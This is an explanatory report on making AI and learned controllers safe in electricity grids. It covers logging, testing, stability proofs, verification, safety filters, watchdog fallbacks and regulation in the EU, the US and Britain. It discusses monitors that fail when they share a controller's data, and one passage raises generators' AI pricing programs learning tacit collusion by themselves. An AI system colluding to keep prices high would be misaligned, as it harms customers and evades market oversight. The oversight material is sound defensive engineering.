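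Suppose a power line will trip in 12 minutes and an assistant recommends opening another line to prevent it. The operator needs 8 minutes to check the recommendation and 2 to carry it out, which leaves 2 to spare. If the check reveals a mistake, the operator has only 4 minutes left, and finding another remedy may take 10. To allow time for a replacement, the assistant would have to send its recommendation at least 8 minutes earlier, or include a second option that the operator can check at the same time.

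### What a usable decision record contains

After a failure, engineers need to find out whether the data, the program, the operator's decision or the equipment was at fault. An expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026), which reported the comment on 22 October, identifies outputs that companies cannot audit as one obstacle to wider use. The comment is one expert's judgement, not a survey, but ordinary grid equipment has the same weakness.

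Investigators could not establish why some generators had disconnected before the Iberian blackout, because fault records were missing or incomplete, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring*. A protection relay follows a fairly simple rule, yet even its action can be impossible to explain without a record. An AI system's behaviour depends on much more, and Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, attributes the difficulty of reproducing it to unpredictable models and to the data, configurations and policies around them.

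A usable record would therefore contain:

- every input as the program received it, with its time, source and any value that software filled in
- the exact version of the model, its settings, its instructions and the network model it used
- every tool call and result, including the options the program tested and rejected
- the recommendation, any warning about its reliability, and what appeared on the operator's screen
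- who approved, changed or rejected it, and how long they took
- the command that reached the equipment, and what the grid did next

Voltage on the sunny feeder went over the limit because the control centre had overestimated household demand. If the log held only the command and the voltage, an engineer might suspect the inverter. A full record, including the inputs, would show that the demand figure was an estimate and not a reading.

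A record also lets engineers investigate a decision by rerunning it. A learned voltage controller will normally give the same output if its version and inputs are the same. Engineers can then correct one input, such as household demand, and see whether the controller chooses a different setting. This test gives stronger evidence of the reason for a decision than an explanation that a language model writes afterwards.

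Language models are harder to replay, because their output may be partly random and a supplier can withdraw an old version. The company should therefore save the model's full input and output text. If the same version is available, repeating the request several times with one part of the input changed can still show whether that part tends to affect the answer.

Storage is rarely an obstacle for slow decisions. A controller that reads 500 values every 15 minutes produces 48,000 numbers a day, which would take less than half a megabyte. One that acts every 100 milliseconds on the same number of readings produces about 3.5 gigabytes a day. A company could keep that controller's most recent readings temporarily and save them permanently when a disturbance occurs, as fault recorders do.

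Event records also need accurate timestamps. If a command is timestamped three seconds late, it may seem to come after a voltage rise that it caused. In the Iberian collapse, a three-second error would have been enough to reverse the apparent order of the two largest disconnections and the loss of step. The investigators recommended that companies be able to provide standard records within 24 hours of a major event, and that operators save a common model of the grid immediately after the event.

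Routine records are useful even when nothing fails. If a check normally takes two minutes but an operator approves most recommendations within five seconds, the company can tell that the operator isn't really checking them.

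## Testing, proving and limiting an automated controller

A decision record helps engineers explain a mistake after it happens. Before a company lets a controller operate equipment, it also needs evidence that mistakes will be rare and limits on the damage they can do. The amount of evidence it needs depends on the controller's job.

### Where a mistake costs most

The consequences of a mistake depend on how much harm it does, how quickly the harm follows and whether anyone can reverse it.

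| Use | What a mistake can do | Time to catch it | Can operators reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting tomorrow's demand | Leave too little reserve | Hours | Yes, by buying more reserve, often at a higher price |
| Scheduling maintenance | Miss a failing transformer | Weeks or months | Until the transformer fails |
| Locating faults | Send a crew to dig in the wrong place | Hours | Yes, after a longer power cut |
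| Setting inverters | Push voltage outside its limits | Seconds to minutes | Usually, with the next setting |
| Switching lines | Overload other lines | Minutes | Only before more lines trip |
| Protection | Leave a fault connected | Milliseconds | No, if the fault has damaged equipment or hurt someone |

*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory in the United States, ranks several uses of AI by the harm that could follow if a system's inputs or training became corrupted. Predictive maintenance ranked lowest, followed by validation of models and data, then fault location. Autonomous grid control, including protection, ranked highest. The criteria included the size and length of a power cut, safety and cost. Stewart and colleagues warn that the same use can rank differently at another company, depending on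 how heavily its operations rely on the AI.

They also rated the harm from not using AI as high for fault detection, moderate for autonomous control and low for predictive maintenance. These are qualitative judgements, but together the two rankings suggest that fault location is a better place to start than autonomous control, because a utility loses more by doing without it and a repair crew soon discovers if the location is wrong.

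### What a run of successful tests can show

If a controller fails in a fraction p of trials, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 1/10,000, that chance drops to 5% after about 30,000 trials, so a company needs about that many trials without a failure to claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. If one trial fails, the company needs about 47,000 in total to make the same claim.

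A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 decisions may still be too high. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day, so it would fail about once every 35 days. To claim no more than one failure in ten years, the company would need about 3 million successful trials.

On a live feeder, the controller would make 30,000 decisions in 104 days, but they would not be independent, because one sunny afternoon produces dozens of nearly identical decisions. If each day counts as a single trial, 30,000 trials would take 82 years.

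A simulator can run that many trials quickly, but the results are only as reliable as the simulator is accurate. If it has the wrong resistance for a cable, every trial contains that error, and running more trials won't correct it. Stewart and colleagues estimate the combined inaccuracy of simulated data at around 10%, and add that such data often leave out unusual cases that occur on real grids.

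Random trials also tend to miss the worst case. Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, trained neural networks to decide which lines to switch off when wildfire risk is high. An exact optimiser needs more than 15 hours on a 118-bus grid, too slow for a same-day decision. The researchers then searched for the combination of demand and fire risk at which the neural networks' choices would cut off the most customers, even after dispatchers had adjusted generation as well as possible.

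On test networks of up to 118 buses, the search always found more lost load than random sampling did. Its result is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because a worse combination may exist. A search like this can therefore show that a controller is unsafe, but finding no serious failure doesn't prove that the controller is safe.

### From the laboratory to the live grid

In a hardware-in-the-loop test, engineers connect the real controller to a computer that simulates the grid in real time. The simulator calculates a voltage, sends it to the controller as if it came from a meter, and uses the controller's response in the next calculation. Engineers can delay a message, freeze a sensor or disconnect a line without affecting any customers. They may find, for example, that the controller calculates the right setting but sends it too late. The test would not reveal an error in the simulated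 network.

The next step is usually shadow mode, in which the controller receives live measurements and records what it would do while the existing controls run the grid. Stewart and colleagues recommend doing this for some months. Live data contain problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a sensor that reports zero when it is offline.

However, a controller's proposals aren't carried out in shadow mode, so the log doesn't record their effects. On the sunny feeder, the existing controls might be absorbing 0.3 of reactive power, which keeps voltage at 1.048 per unit. The new controller reads 1.048 and proposes to absorb nothing, because voltage is within the limit of 1.05. The log shows no violation, but if the new controller were in charge, voltage would rise to 1.06. Engineers can find this mistake by running the logged proposals through a power flow, but that again relies on a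 model of the network.

Staged release then gives the controller real authority over a small amount of equipment, usually with a person approving each action at first. Stewart and colleagues would allow closed-loop control of specific functions after clear success, such as recommendations that are correct 99% of the time. That accuracy might be good enough for an advisory tool, but a controller that makes 288 decisions a day would make about three mistakes daily.

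A small first stage is likely to reveal common problems but not rare ones. If a fault appears on 1 feeder-day in 10,000, a trial on 10 feeders for 30 days has only a 3% chance of revealing it. On 1,000 feeders, the same fault would appear about every ten days. Each stage should therefore be small enough for the grid to withstand a failure of all the equipment in it.

Retraining complicates all of these tests. Stewart and colleagues recommend retraining or revalidating models periodically, perhaps every year, because grids and their users change. But retraining produces a new controller, so 30,000 successful trials of the old one are only indirect evidence of how the new one will behave.

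### Controllers built to be stable

Mathematical proof can cover untested cases. One approach restricts the shape of a learned control rule so that the grid must settle after a disturbance, whatever else the controller learns.

Frequency control provides a simple example. Let f be the frequency error, M the grid's inertia, D its natural damping and u(f) the controller's response. After a disturbance has passed,

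M × (rate of change of f) = −Df − u(f)

The quantity E = ½Mf², called a Lyapunov function, is zero only when the error is zero. It changes at the rate −Df² − f·u(f). If the controller always pushes against the error, u(f) has the same sign as f, so both terms are negative and E keeps falling until the error disappears. The proof holds however strongly the controller is trained to respond to each error.

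With many generators, the response also has to increase steadily with the error. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Primary Frequency Control* (2020) built this condition into a neural network. In simulation, the controller outperformed ordinary droop control, while learning without the condition could produce unstable controllers.

Voltage control needs a similar restriction, and it must cover all the controllers together. For example, suppose that on the sunny feeder, with P at 0.5, each inverter absorbs k × (V − 1.03) of reactive power, where V is the last voltage reading. Each round then multiplies any disturbance by −0.04 times the sum of the inverters' k values.

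| Inverters at the end of the feeder | Multiplier per round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One, with k = 5 | −0.2 | Settles at 1.055 |
| One, with k = 15 | −0.6 | Settles at 1.049 |
| Two, each with k = 15 | −1.2 | Swings grow until the inverters reach their limits |

A rule that works well for one inverter can thus fail when a second inverter also uses it. In the first row, the voltage is stable but stays above 1.05, so proving stability doesn't guarantee that the voltage will be within its limits.

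*Decentralized Safe Reinforcement Learning for Voltage Control* (2021) describes inverter controllers trained to use only local measurements and remain stable when operating together. In simulation, they performed better than both linear controllers and neural networks that weren't constrained to be stable.

Earlier methods required each inverter to absorb more as its own voltage rose. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) relaxes this by applying the condition to all the controllers collectively. Roughly, engineers multiply each inverter's change in voltage by its change in absorption, and the sum of these products must never be negative. For example, if voltages at two inverters rise by 0.02 and 0.01, the first may absorb 0.1 more while the second absorbs 0.05 less, because 0.002 − 0.0005 is positive. This lets inverters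 that exchange readings divide the absorption among themselves better.

These proofs assume that the equations describe the real grid well enough, that readings arrive promptly and that the inverters have enough capacity. Because the guarantee comes from the controllers' shape, engineers don't have to search every possible state of the network, so a larger network doesn't necessarily make the proof much harder. Evidence from realistic systems is still small in scale. Tests of the 2025 method used operating data from the University of California, San Diego's microgrid, which serves a single campus.

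### Checking a trained network over a range of inputs

Neural-network verification calculates an upper bound on how far an existing network could violate a limit for any input within a chosen range, including inputs that nobody has tested.

Many neural networks are built from units that output max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of their inputs. Suppose a network adds two such units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x), for x between −1 and 1. Each unit outputs at most 1, so adding their limits gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because only one unit can be active at a time. The verifier can find this exact maximum by splitting the range at zero and checking each half.

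A large network may need very many splits. Verifiers therefore enclose each unit's output between straight lines, which gives a tighter ceiling than the simple method above, and split the range only where splitting helps most. If time runs out, the ceiling is still valid but may be far too high.

In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) applied this to neural networks that predict the cheapest safe operating point of a transmission grid from its loads. They considered every combination of loads between 60% and 100% of nominal. They also trained a second version of each network with a penalty on the calculated ceiling, to improve the network's worst case.

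| Buses | Ordinary training: worst in tests | Ordinary training: proven ceiling | Penalised training: worst in tests | Penalised training: proven ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.03 | 1.32 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.13 | 2.73 | 0.08 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

*Largest voltage violation, per unit, in 5,000 test cases and over the whole range of loads, for networks that predict every voltage.*

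On the 793-bus grid, a company that relied on tests alone would have chosen the network with ordinary training, whose proven ceiling on violations is 150 times higher. A violation of 53 per unit is physically absurd, so that figure probably reflects a loose calculation more than real danger, but it also means that nobody has ruled out a serious violation.

Even the improved ceiling of 0.35 per unit is too high for control-room use, because with an upper voltage limit of 1.05 it would allow a voltage of 1.40. The true worst case lies between 0.05 and 0.35, and Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling may need to be lowered before widespread use. Their best result was on the 57-bus grid, where they proved that the predicted flows would never overload a line.

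The proof is also about the voltages the network predicts, which may differ from those on the real grid. On the 793-bus grid, the predictions of the network trained with penalties matched total demand to within about 1% but were off by about 15% on average at individual loads. A second design avoids this by predicting only generator settings and leaving the rest to a power-flow solver. Its ceilings for generator voltage were lower, at most 0.10 per unit, but the method couldn't verify line flows or the other voltages because the solver calculated them.

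Giraud and colleagues describe this as the largest full check of voltages, line flows and generator limits so far. *Scalable Exact Verification of Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Optimal Power Flow* (2024) checked grids of up to 2,869 buses, but used a simplified power flow model that ignores voltage and reactive power. In most cases, its search found violations almost twice as large as the worst violation in the dataset.

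### A certificate for each answer

A company can also check each answer as it arrives, without proving anything about the whole range of inputs. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, trained one neural network to propose a dispatch and another to calculate a lower bound on the cost of any dispatch. If the proposal costs too much more than this bound, a conventional solver computes the dispatch instead.

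The market example shows how to calculate a minimum cost without knowing the best dispatch. Plants A and B can each produce 60 megawatts, at €20 and €40 per megawatt-hour, and demand is 100 megawatts. At a trial price of €38, customers would pay €3,800 an hour. Plant A could earn at most 60 × (38 − 20) = €1,080 an hour above its costs, and B couldn't make a profit. Production must therefore cost at least 3,800 − 1,080 = €2,720 an hour, whichever plants run.

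If the first network proposes 58 megawatts from A and 42 from B, production costs €2,840, which is 4.4% more than that minimum. This exceeds a tolerance of 2%, so the solver takes over, even though the proposal was only 1.4% above the optimum of €2,800. A poor trial price can therefore waste some time, but it can't cause the check to accept a proposal more than 2% above the optimum.

On a 9,241-bus test system based on the European grid, the combination was up to 925 times faster than the solver alone when the tolerance was 1%, and over 1,000 times faster when it was 2%. But the certificate covers only cost. The calculation ignores voltage and stability, and it adds a large cost penalty for overloading a line instead of forbidding it. The combination is better suited to planning studies that need thousands of dispatches than to direct control.

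### A safety filter on the sunny feeder

A safety filter checks every action before it reaches the equipment and replaces any that would break a limit with the nearest one that wouldn't. Training with constraints, by contrast, lowers the average violation.

On the sunny feeder, a learned controller proposes P = 0.5 and Q = −0.1. The filter predicts a voltage of

1.03 + 0.06 × 0.5 − 0.04 × 0.1 = 1.056

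which is 0.006 over the limit. To find the nearest allowed action, the filter divides this excess by 0.06² + 0.04², which gives 1.154. It then lowers P by 0.06 × 1.154 and Q by 0.04 × 1.154. The result is P = 0.431 and Q = −0.146, for a voltage of exactly 1.05.

The nearest action isn't necessarily the best one. This filter cuts active power by 14% because it weights changes in P and Q equally. If the inverter is rated for at least 0.56, it could keep P at 0.5 and absorb 0.25 of reactive power, which also gives 1.05. The designer therefore has to decide how much weight to give each kind of change.

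An error in the filter's model is a more serious problem. If the true coefficient of P is 0.08 instead of 0.06, the filtered action gives a voltage of 1.059. This exceeds the limit, even though the filter's arithmetic was correct and its log shows a voltage within the limit.

A designer who knows that the coefficient could be as high as 0.08 can use that value in the filter. The nearest allowed action is then P = 0.34 and Q = −0.18, which is safe whether the coefficient is 0.06 or 0.08. But it cuts active power by 32%, and if the coefficient is really 0.06, voltage would be only 1.043 and much of that cut would be unnecessary. Better knowledge of the network can therefore keep voltage safe with a smaller cut in power.

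### Evidence that the controller does not share

A voltage meter at the end of the feeder would reveal the filter's mistake. The meter reads 1.059 when the filter predicted 1.05, so the software can lower the filter's limit by the 0.009 difference until an engineer corrects the model. If the controller then proposes the same action, the filtered version brings the voltage to about 1.048.

The meter helps because its reading doesn't depend on the model, whereas a second program that uses the same coefficient would approve the same action. In *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, Xia (2026) found that a check using the same data as an AI agent gives little protection when those data are false, but that independent meter readings restore most of that protection.

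Independent readings are most useful for actions that can wait for them. A company that wants to let solar owners export more power can take a reading before it raises the export limit. If smart meters report only once every 15 minutes or less often, the company may need to install its own sensor.

### Fallback to a simple controller

A filter can correct a single bad action, but sometimes the controller shouldn't be choosing actions at all, for example when its readings are missing or conditions are unlike any in its training. Stewart and colleagues recommend using a separate "watchdog" program to monitor the AI's inputs and processing time, and returning to manual control or conservative rules when something is wrong. They also recommend that operators always have an off-switch.

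The fallback should be simple enough that engineers can predict what it will do. On the feeder, it could limit P to 0.25 and leave Q at zero. This keeps voltage at or below 1.05 for either value of the coefficient and requires no messages or forecasts. Customers lose more solar output than under a good controller, so the company has a reason to repair the fault quickly.

The watchdog also has to switch early enough for the fallback to act in time. If voltage is rising by 0.002 a second and the fallback takes five seconds to act, the switch has to happen by the time voltage reaches 1.04. The watchdog shouldn't return control to the AI as soon as voltage drops, because the two controllers could then alternate for hours. Setting a minimum time in fallback, or requiring an engineer to restore the AI, prevents this.

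Fallback can itself cause a common-mode failure, for example if every home battery in a large fleet stops when a cloud service fails. Fallback rules for such fleets should change output gradually or let each device keep running safely on its own measurements.

### Why protection relays stay separate

A line's protection relay needs to work when a learned controller overloads the line, even if the controller, its filter and its communication links have all failed. The relay therefore needs its own measurements and its own path to the circuit breaker. The controller shouldn't be able to change the relay's settings, because one faulty update could then both cause an overload and disable the protection against it.

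A company also can't rely on relays as its main defence against a bad controller. Relays protect equipment by disconnecting it, which can cause problems elsewhere on the grid, as it did in the Iberian blackout. The controller has to keep the grid far enough from its limits that relays rarely need to act.

### What a safety case would have to argue

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. For a controller that sets the inverters on a group of feeders, it would have to argue that:

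- the controller can operate only named equipment, and the grid can withstand the sudden loss or reversal of all the power it controls
- over a stated range of sunshine, demand and network layouts, voltage settles and stays within its limits, even if the network model is wrong by a stated amount
- other software detects conditions outside that range and switches to the fallback in time
- at least one check uses measurements that the controller and its filter do not
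- protection works without any of this software.

Different claims about a controller need different evidence. A stability proof can show that voltage settles, but the company needs a filter or a verified ceiling to show that it settles within the limits. Hardware tests can show that the fallback takes over in time. Field measurements have to establish how wrong the network model might be, because no proof based on the model can establish that.

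The argument is easiest to get wrong where it combines several safeguards. Suppose the controller proposes a bad setting once in 1,000 decisions, and in tests the filter misses 1 bad setting in 100. If the two failures are independent, a bad setting gets through once in 100,000 decisions. But if the controller and the filter use the same wrong coefficient, the filter may miss every bad setting that the coefficient causes, and bad settings could get through at a rate close to 1 in 1,000. The company therefore has to show what the safeguards have in common before it multiplies their failure rates.

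A safety case also has to include the conditions under which it stops being valid. A new solar farm could take the feeder outside the conditions that engineers tested, and retraining produces a controller they haven't tested. The company should decide in advance which tests and proofs it will repeat after each kind of change, and whether the feeder will run on its fallback until that work is finished.

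## Rules for AI in electricity networks

The rules where a company operates determine whether it has to produce this kind of safety case. Most electricity rules predate learned controllers. They place duties on companies and generally let them choose their own software.

### Who answers for a failure today

The owner of a distribution network is usually responsible for the voltage its customers receive and the condition of its wires. A system operator is responsible for frequency and for keeping the grid secure when equipment fails, although in many places one company both owns and operates the network. An aggregator, which runs a virtual power plant, has to deliver the power it sold. Equipment makers are responsible for defects and for meeting the technical standards for connecting to the grid.

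Suppose a distribution company buys a learned voltage controller, and a bad setting damages appliances on one street. The supplier trained the controller in a simulator using the company's cable data, some of which were wrong. When the damage occurred, an aggregator's batteries were discharging in a pattern that the training had not included. The regulator can hold the company to its voltage duty without working out which of these problems caused the damage. Deciding who finally pays is harder, because the company and the supplier can dispute whether the training or the data was at fault.

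Mondaq's *Legal Considerations For AI Deployment In The Power Sector* (2026), a law-firm article about American generating companies, says that an injured party might sue the AI supplier over a defective product, or the generating company for poor testing or oversight. If AI controlled a safety-critical system, a court might impose liability without proof of fault. Ordinary insurance policies may exclude losses that AI causes.

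The article also raises the question of whether a company faces the same penalties when an AI decision, rather than a human one, breaks a reliability standard. It probably does, since the standards bind the company however it reached the decision. But in the United States, penalties also depend on whether the company had a compliance programme, reported the violation itself and cooperated with investigators, so good records could reduce the penalty.

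In the European Union, a new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product if it goes on the market after 9 December 2026. A court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. The presumption helps a householder claiming for a ruined freezer, but the directive compensates only individuals, so a network company's protection depends on its contract with the supplier.

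### What the EU counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most of its duties on "high-risk" systems, which include those intended for use as safety components in the supply of electricity.

The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Programs that only follow rules written by people fall outside the definition. A learned voltage controller is therefore an AI system, while ordinary droop control and the old German 50.2-hertz shutdown rule are not. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also exclude some programs that only speed up established optimisation methods, so they might exempt some neural networks that approximate power-flow calculations.

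The term "safety component" is harder to apply. The Act defines it as a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The preamble describes safety components of infrastructure more narrowly, as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need to function, such as a system for monitoring water pressure.

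Oddly, under a literal reading of the preamble, an AI system that monitors a voltage controller would be high-risk, while the controller itself might not be if the feeder couldn't run without it. A preamble guides interpretation but doesn't override the Act's articles, so a company that relied on this reading would be taking a risk.

The Act also exempts listed uses that pose no significant risk, such as a system that only prepares material for a person's assessment.

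### Three cases under the AI Act

A learned controller that sets inverters without a person's approval is probably high-risk if the company relies on it to keep voltage within limits, because its failure could damage property and it does more than prepare a decision. The classification is less clear if the controller only reduces losses while a separate filter and droop control enforce the limits. The supplier could then argue that the controller has no safety function and that its failure would endanger nobody, but it would need evidence that the filter and droop control are independent of the controller.

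A demand forecast usually falls outside the high-risk class. It estimates tomorrow's consumption, and a dispatcher or another program then decides how much reserve to buy. But if a program uses the same forecast to cut off customers automatically in response to a predicted shortage, an error could leave a hospital without power. The forecast would then be part of a system with a safety function, even if the forecasting model were unchanged.

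A virtual power plant is the hardest of the three to classify. Software that decides when to sell stored energy has a commercial purpose, which suggests that it is not a safety component. But if the aggregator also sells fast reserves to support frequency, the software helps protect the grid. A fault in commercial software could still cause a large swing in power, but the size of the swing alone would not decide the classification, because the Act sets no threshold in megawatts and classifies a system largely by the purpose its supplier states.

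Agent-based models used for planning seem to fall outside the high-risk class because they don't control anything. A general-purpose language model isn't high-risk merely because an engineer uses it to write reports. However, a utility that adapts one to operate switches could become its "provider" and take on the duties that the Act normally places on the developer.

### What provider and operator would have to do

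The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks throughout its life, check the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, and build in logging and a way for people to oversee it. The provider must also show that the system is accurate, robust and secure. For electricity, the Act lets the provider do this assessment itself, without an outside body.

The deployer, the Act's term for the company that uses the system, must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. A utility that develops a controller for its own use has the duties of both provider and deployer.

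Providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, or within two days if it causes a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It is unclear whether a power cut that ends the next morning counts as irreversible, but the 15-day deadline would still apply if the cut seriously harmed someone's health or property. Companies that break the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

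These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as electricity supply, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Under the 2024 text, systems already on the market when the duties start are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A company that installs a controller in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting the new requirements. Retraining might end that exemption, depending on how much it changes the design.

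The delay doesn't leave European grids unregulated. The operating limits and the N-1 criterion described earlier already apply, whatever software an operator uses.

### What North American standards cover

NERC writes mandatory reliability standards for the bulk power system, and FERC approves and enforces them in the United States. The standards cover areas such as operating limits, reserves, protection and the training of control-room staff. One standard requires transmission operators to have a monitor that alerts them if their alarm program fails. FirstEnergy had no such monitor in 2003. The standard applies whether or not the alarm program uses AI.

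Separate standards cover cybersecurity. Mondaq lists three that apply to AI systems connected to operating equipment: CIP-005 on the electronic boundary around critical systems, CIP-007 on managing their security, and CIP-010 on controlling changes to them. Mondaq suggests that these standards may be hard to meet when AI models change frequently or run with little human oversight. For example, a utility that retrains a covered controller every week may have to assess and document 52 changes a year.

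The cybersecurity standards focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the bulk grid within 15 minutes. A controller that switches transmission lines would clearly meet that test, but a program that forecasts the next day's demand generally would not, even though a bad forecast could leave the grid short of reserves.

US federal law excludes local distribution from the bulk power system. NERC's standards mainly cover lines at 100 kilovolts or more, and generators above 20 megavolt-amperes or power plants above 75 megavolt-amperes that connect at those voltages. NERC has recently extended some requirements to smaller solar, wind and battery plants, but only those that total at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or more.

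As a result, the rules do not match the risks. They cover a 100-megawatt gas plant connected at 138 kilovolts, but generally not a virtual power plant of 300,000 home batteries with 15 times the capacity, because each battery connects to a low-voltage street cable. State regulators oversee most distribution companies, and technical standards for small inverters govern how each device behaves, but neither necessarily covers the company that can send one command to all the batteries.

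### What NERC has published about AI

NERC's white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations offers advice and imposes no duties. According to the American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, the paper links interest in these tools to the growing complexity of the bulk power system.

Before that, NERC had commented on AI to the US Department of Energy under a 2023 presidential order. *Comments of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* focused on AI's benefits for reliability. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A June 2026 order instead directs agencies to protect infrastructure against AI-enabled risks and to set up a clearinghouse for sharing cybersecurity information with infrastructure operators, according to Mondaq.

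In slides for a March talk, Texas RE (2026), which monitors compliance with NERC's standards in most of Texas, describes AI as applied statistics that "supports human decisions". That description fits a forecasting tool better than a learned controller that acts without approval. NERC's proposed data-centre standards don't cover such controllers either, because they deal with computing sites as customers, not with AI that operates the grid.

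### State regulators ask what utilities are using

According to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson opens formal inquiry* (2026), Arizona opened an inquiry on 24 March that asks electricity, gas and larger water companies how they use AI in areas such as forecasting, storm response and buying equipment. The commission planned a workshop before the end of the year. The announcement stresses efficiency and benefits to customers, and it requests information rather than requiring it. In August, Mondaq described Arizona's inquiry as the only formal state inquiry into AI in the energy industry.

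On 17 September, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities to report on their AI twice a year. The audit covers gas, water and electric utilities (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The reports will describe how companies use AI and what kinds they use, such as machine learning or generative AI, according to WXXI News' *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*. Companies had 60 days, until mid-November, to file the first reports.

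Dennis DiBari of the state's Department of Public Service called the possible failure or misconfiguration of these systems "a new risk category". The commission's chairman, Rory Christian, also acknowledged that AI may bring net benefits to New Yorkers. The commission will use the reports to decide what further rules it needs.

Most of the uses that WXXI News mentions, including inspections, outage modelling and customer service, don't directly control equipment. The reports could therefore be long and still contain little about the riskiest systems. A useful entry for a voltage controller would go beyond a label such as "machine learning for grid operations" and give the number of inverters the controller manages, their total capacity, whether a person approves its actions and what happens when it fails.

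Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel, Claire Coleman, asked the state's utility regulator in October to begin a similar review. Keller (2026) reports that their petition cites statements by the energy companies Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. Tong says the extent of utilities' AI use isn't public.

The petition asks for details of each AI system, the level of human oversight and the companies' internal rules, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*. It also covers metering, power plant maintenance technology and outside suppliers, so the answers could show where several utilities depend on the same supplier. The petition places no duty on utilities unless the regulator acts on it.

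### Britain and the joint cybersecurity guidance

Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, published guidance on ethical AI in 2025. It asks energy companies to consider safety, security, fairness and environmental sustainability, and to match their precautions to the risk of each use. The guidance explains good practice under existing law and creates no new duties, but Ofgem could still act against a company that broke the terms of its licence.

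Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate companies that can control 300 megawatts or more of load through customers' smart appliances. A company would reach that threshold by controlling about 43,000 car chargers of 7 kilowatts each. The threshold applies whether or not the company's software uses AI.

In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from several countries, including the United States, Australia and Britain, issued joint principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise companies to understand AI's particular risks, use AI only where the benefits justify those risks, test and govern it, and make sure people can intervene. They also recommend having a way to bypass AI that fails, and warn against letting language models make safety decisions. Like Ofgem's guidance, the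 principles are voluntary.

### What each instrument compels

| Instrument | List of AI systems | Testing | Human oversight | Incident reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | High-risk systems | Yes, by the provider | Yes | Yes |
| NERC standards | Covered computer systems, with no separate list of AI | Changes to some covered systems | Certified staff in control rooms | Cyber incidents and major disturbances |
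| New York order | Yes, twice a year | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| Connecticut petition, if granted | Yes | None announced | Description only | None announced |
| Arizona inquiry | Requested | No | No | No |
| Ofgem guidance and joint principles | Advice | Advice | Advice | Advice |

The AI Act would impose the most requirements, but only on systems that count as safety components and only from the end of 2027. NERC's standards already apply, but they do not cover most of the equipment that multi-agent control is designed for. New York's order already applies to distribution companies, but a utility could comply with the announced terms by accurately reporting a controller it had never tested.

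### Whether existing rules are enough

Utilities can argue that they are already responsible for how their networks perform. A distribution company that breaks a voltage limit has failed in its duty whether the cause was a learned controller, a badly set transformer or an engineer's mistake. National Grid, a utility in New York, promised to provide the inventory and said it already has policies and controls to protect customer data and comply with the law. Separate AI rules could duplicate this work, and their cost might lead a company to keep an old controller that performs worse.

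The history of grid failures partly supports this argument. A rule limited to AI would not have covered the German solar threshold or the data-centre settings in Virginia, but requirements for how equipment behaves in a disturbance can apply to any controller.

However, duties based on results work less well against rare failures. The regulator has no violation to investigate until a hidden fault appears, and it can't tell from good results that ten companies have bought the same controller. Market rules have a similar problem. Mondaq warns that generators using similar AI could face accusations of tacit collusion, but FERC's rule against manipulation requires evidence of intent or recklessness, which may not exist if the programs learned to keep prices high by themselves.

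The case for new rules is strongest where existing duties leave a gap, especially for aggregators and manufacturers that control large amounts of small equipment. An inventory of AI systems would be an inexpensive first step and wouldn't require regulators to decide in advance which AI methods are dangerous. If it also covered conventional software, it could serve as the register regulators would need to limit how much power one supplier can switch on or off. Testing, fallback and incident-reporting requirements could then depend on how much equipment the software controls and how quickly it acts. A program that drafts maintenance reports would need little more than an entry in the inventory, while one that controls a large fleet of batteries would need a full safety case.
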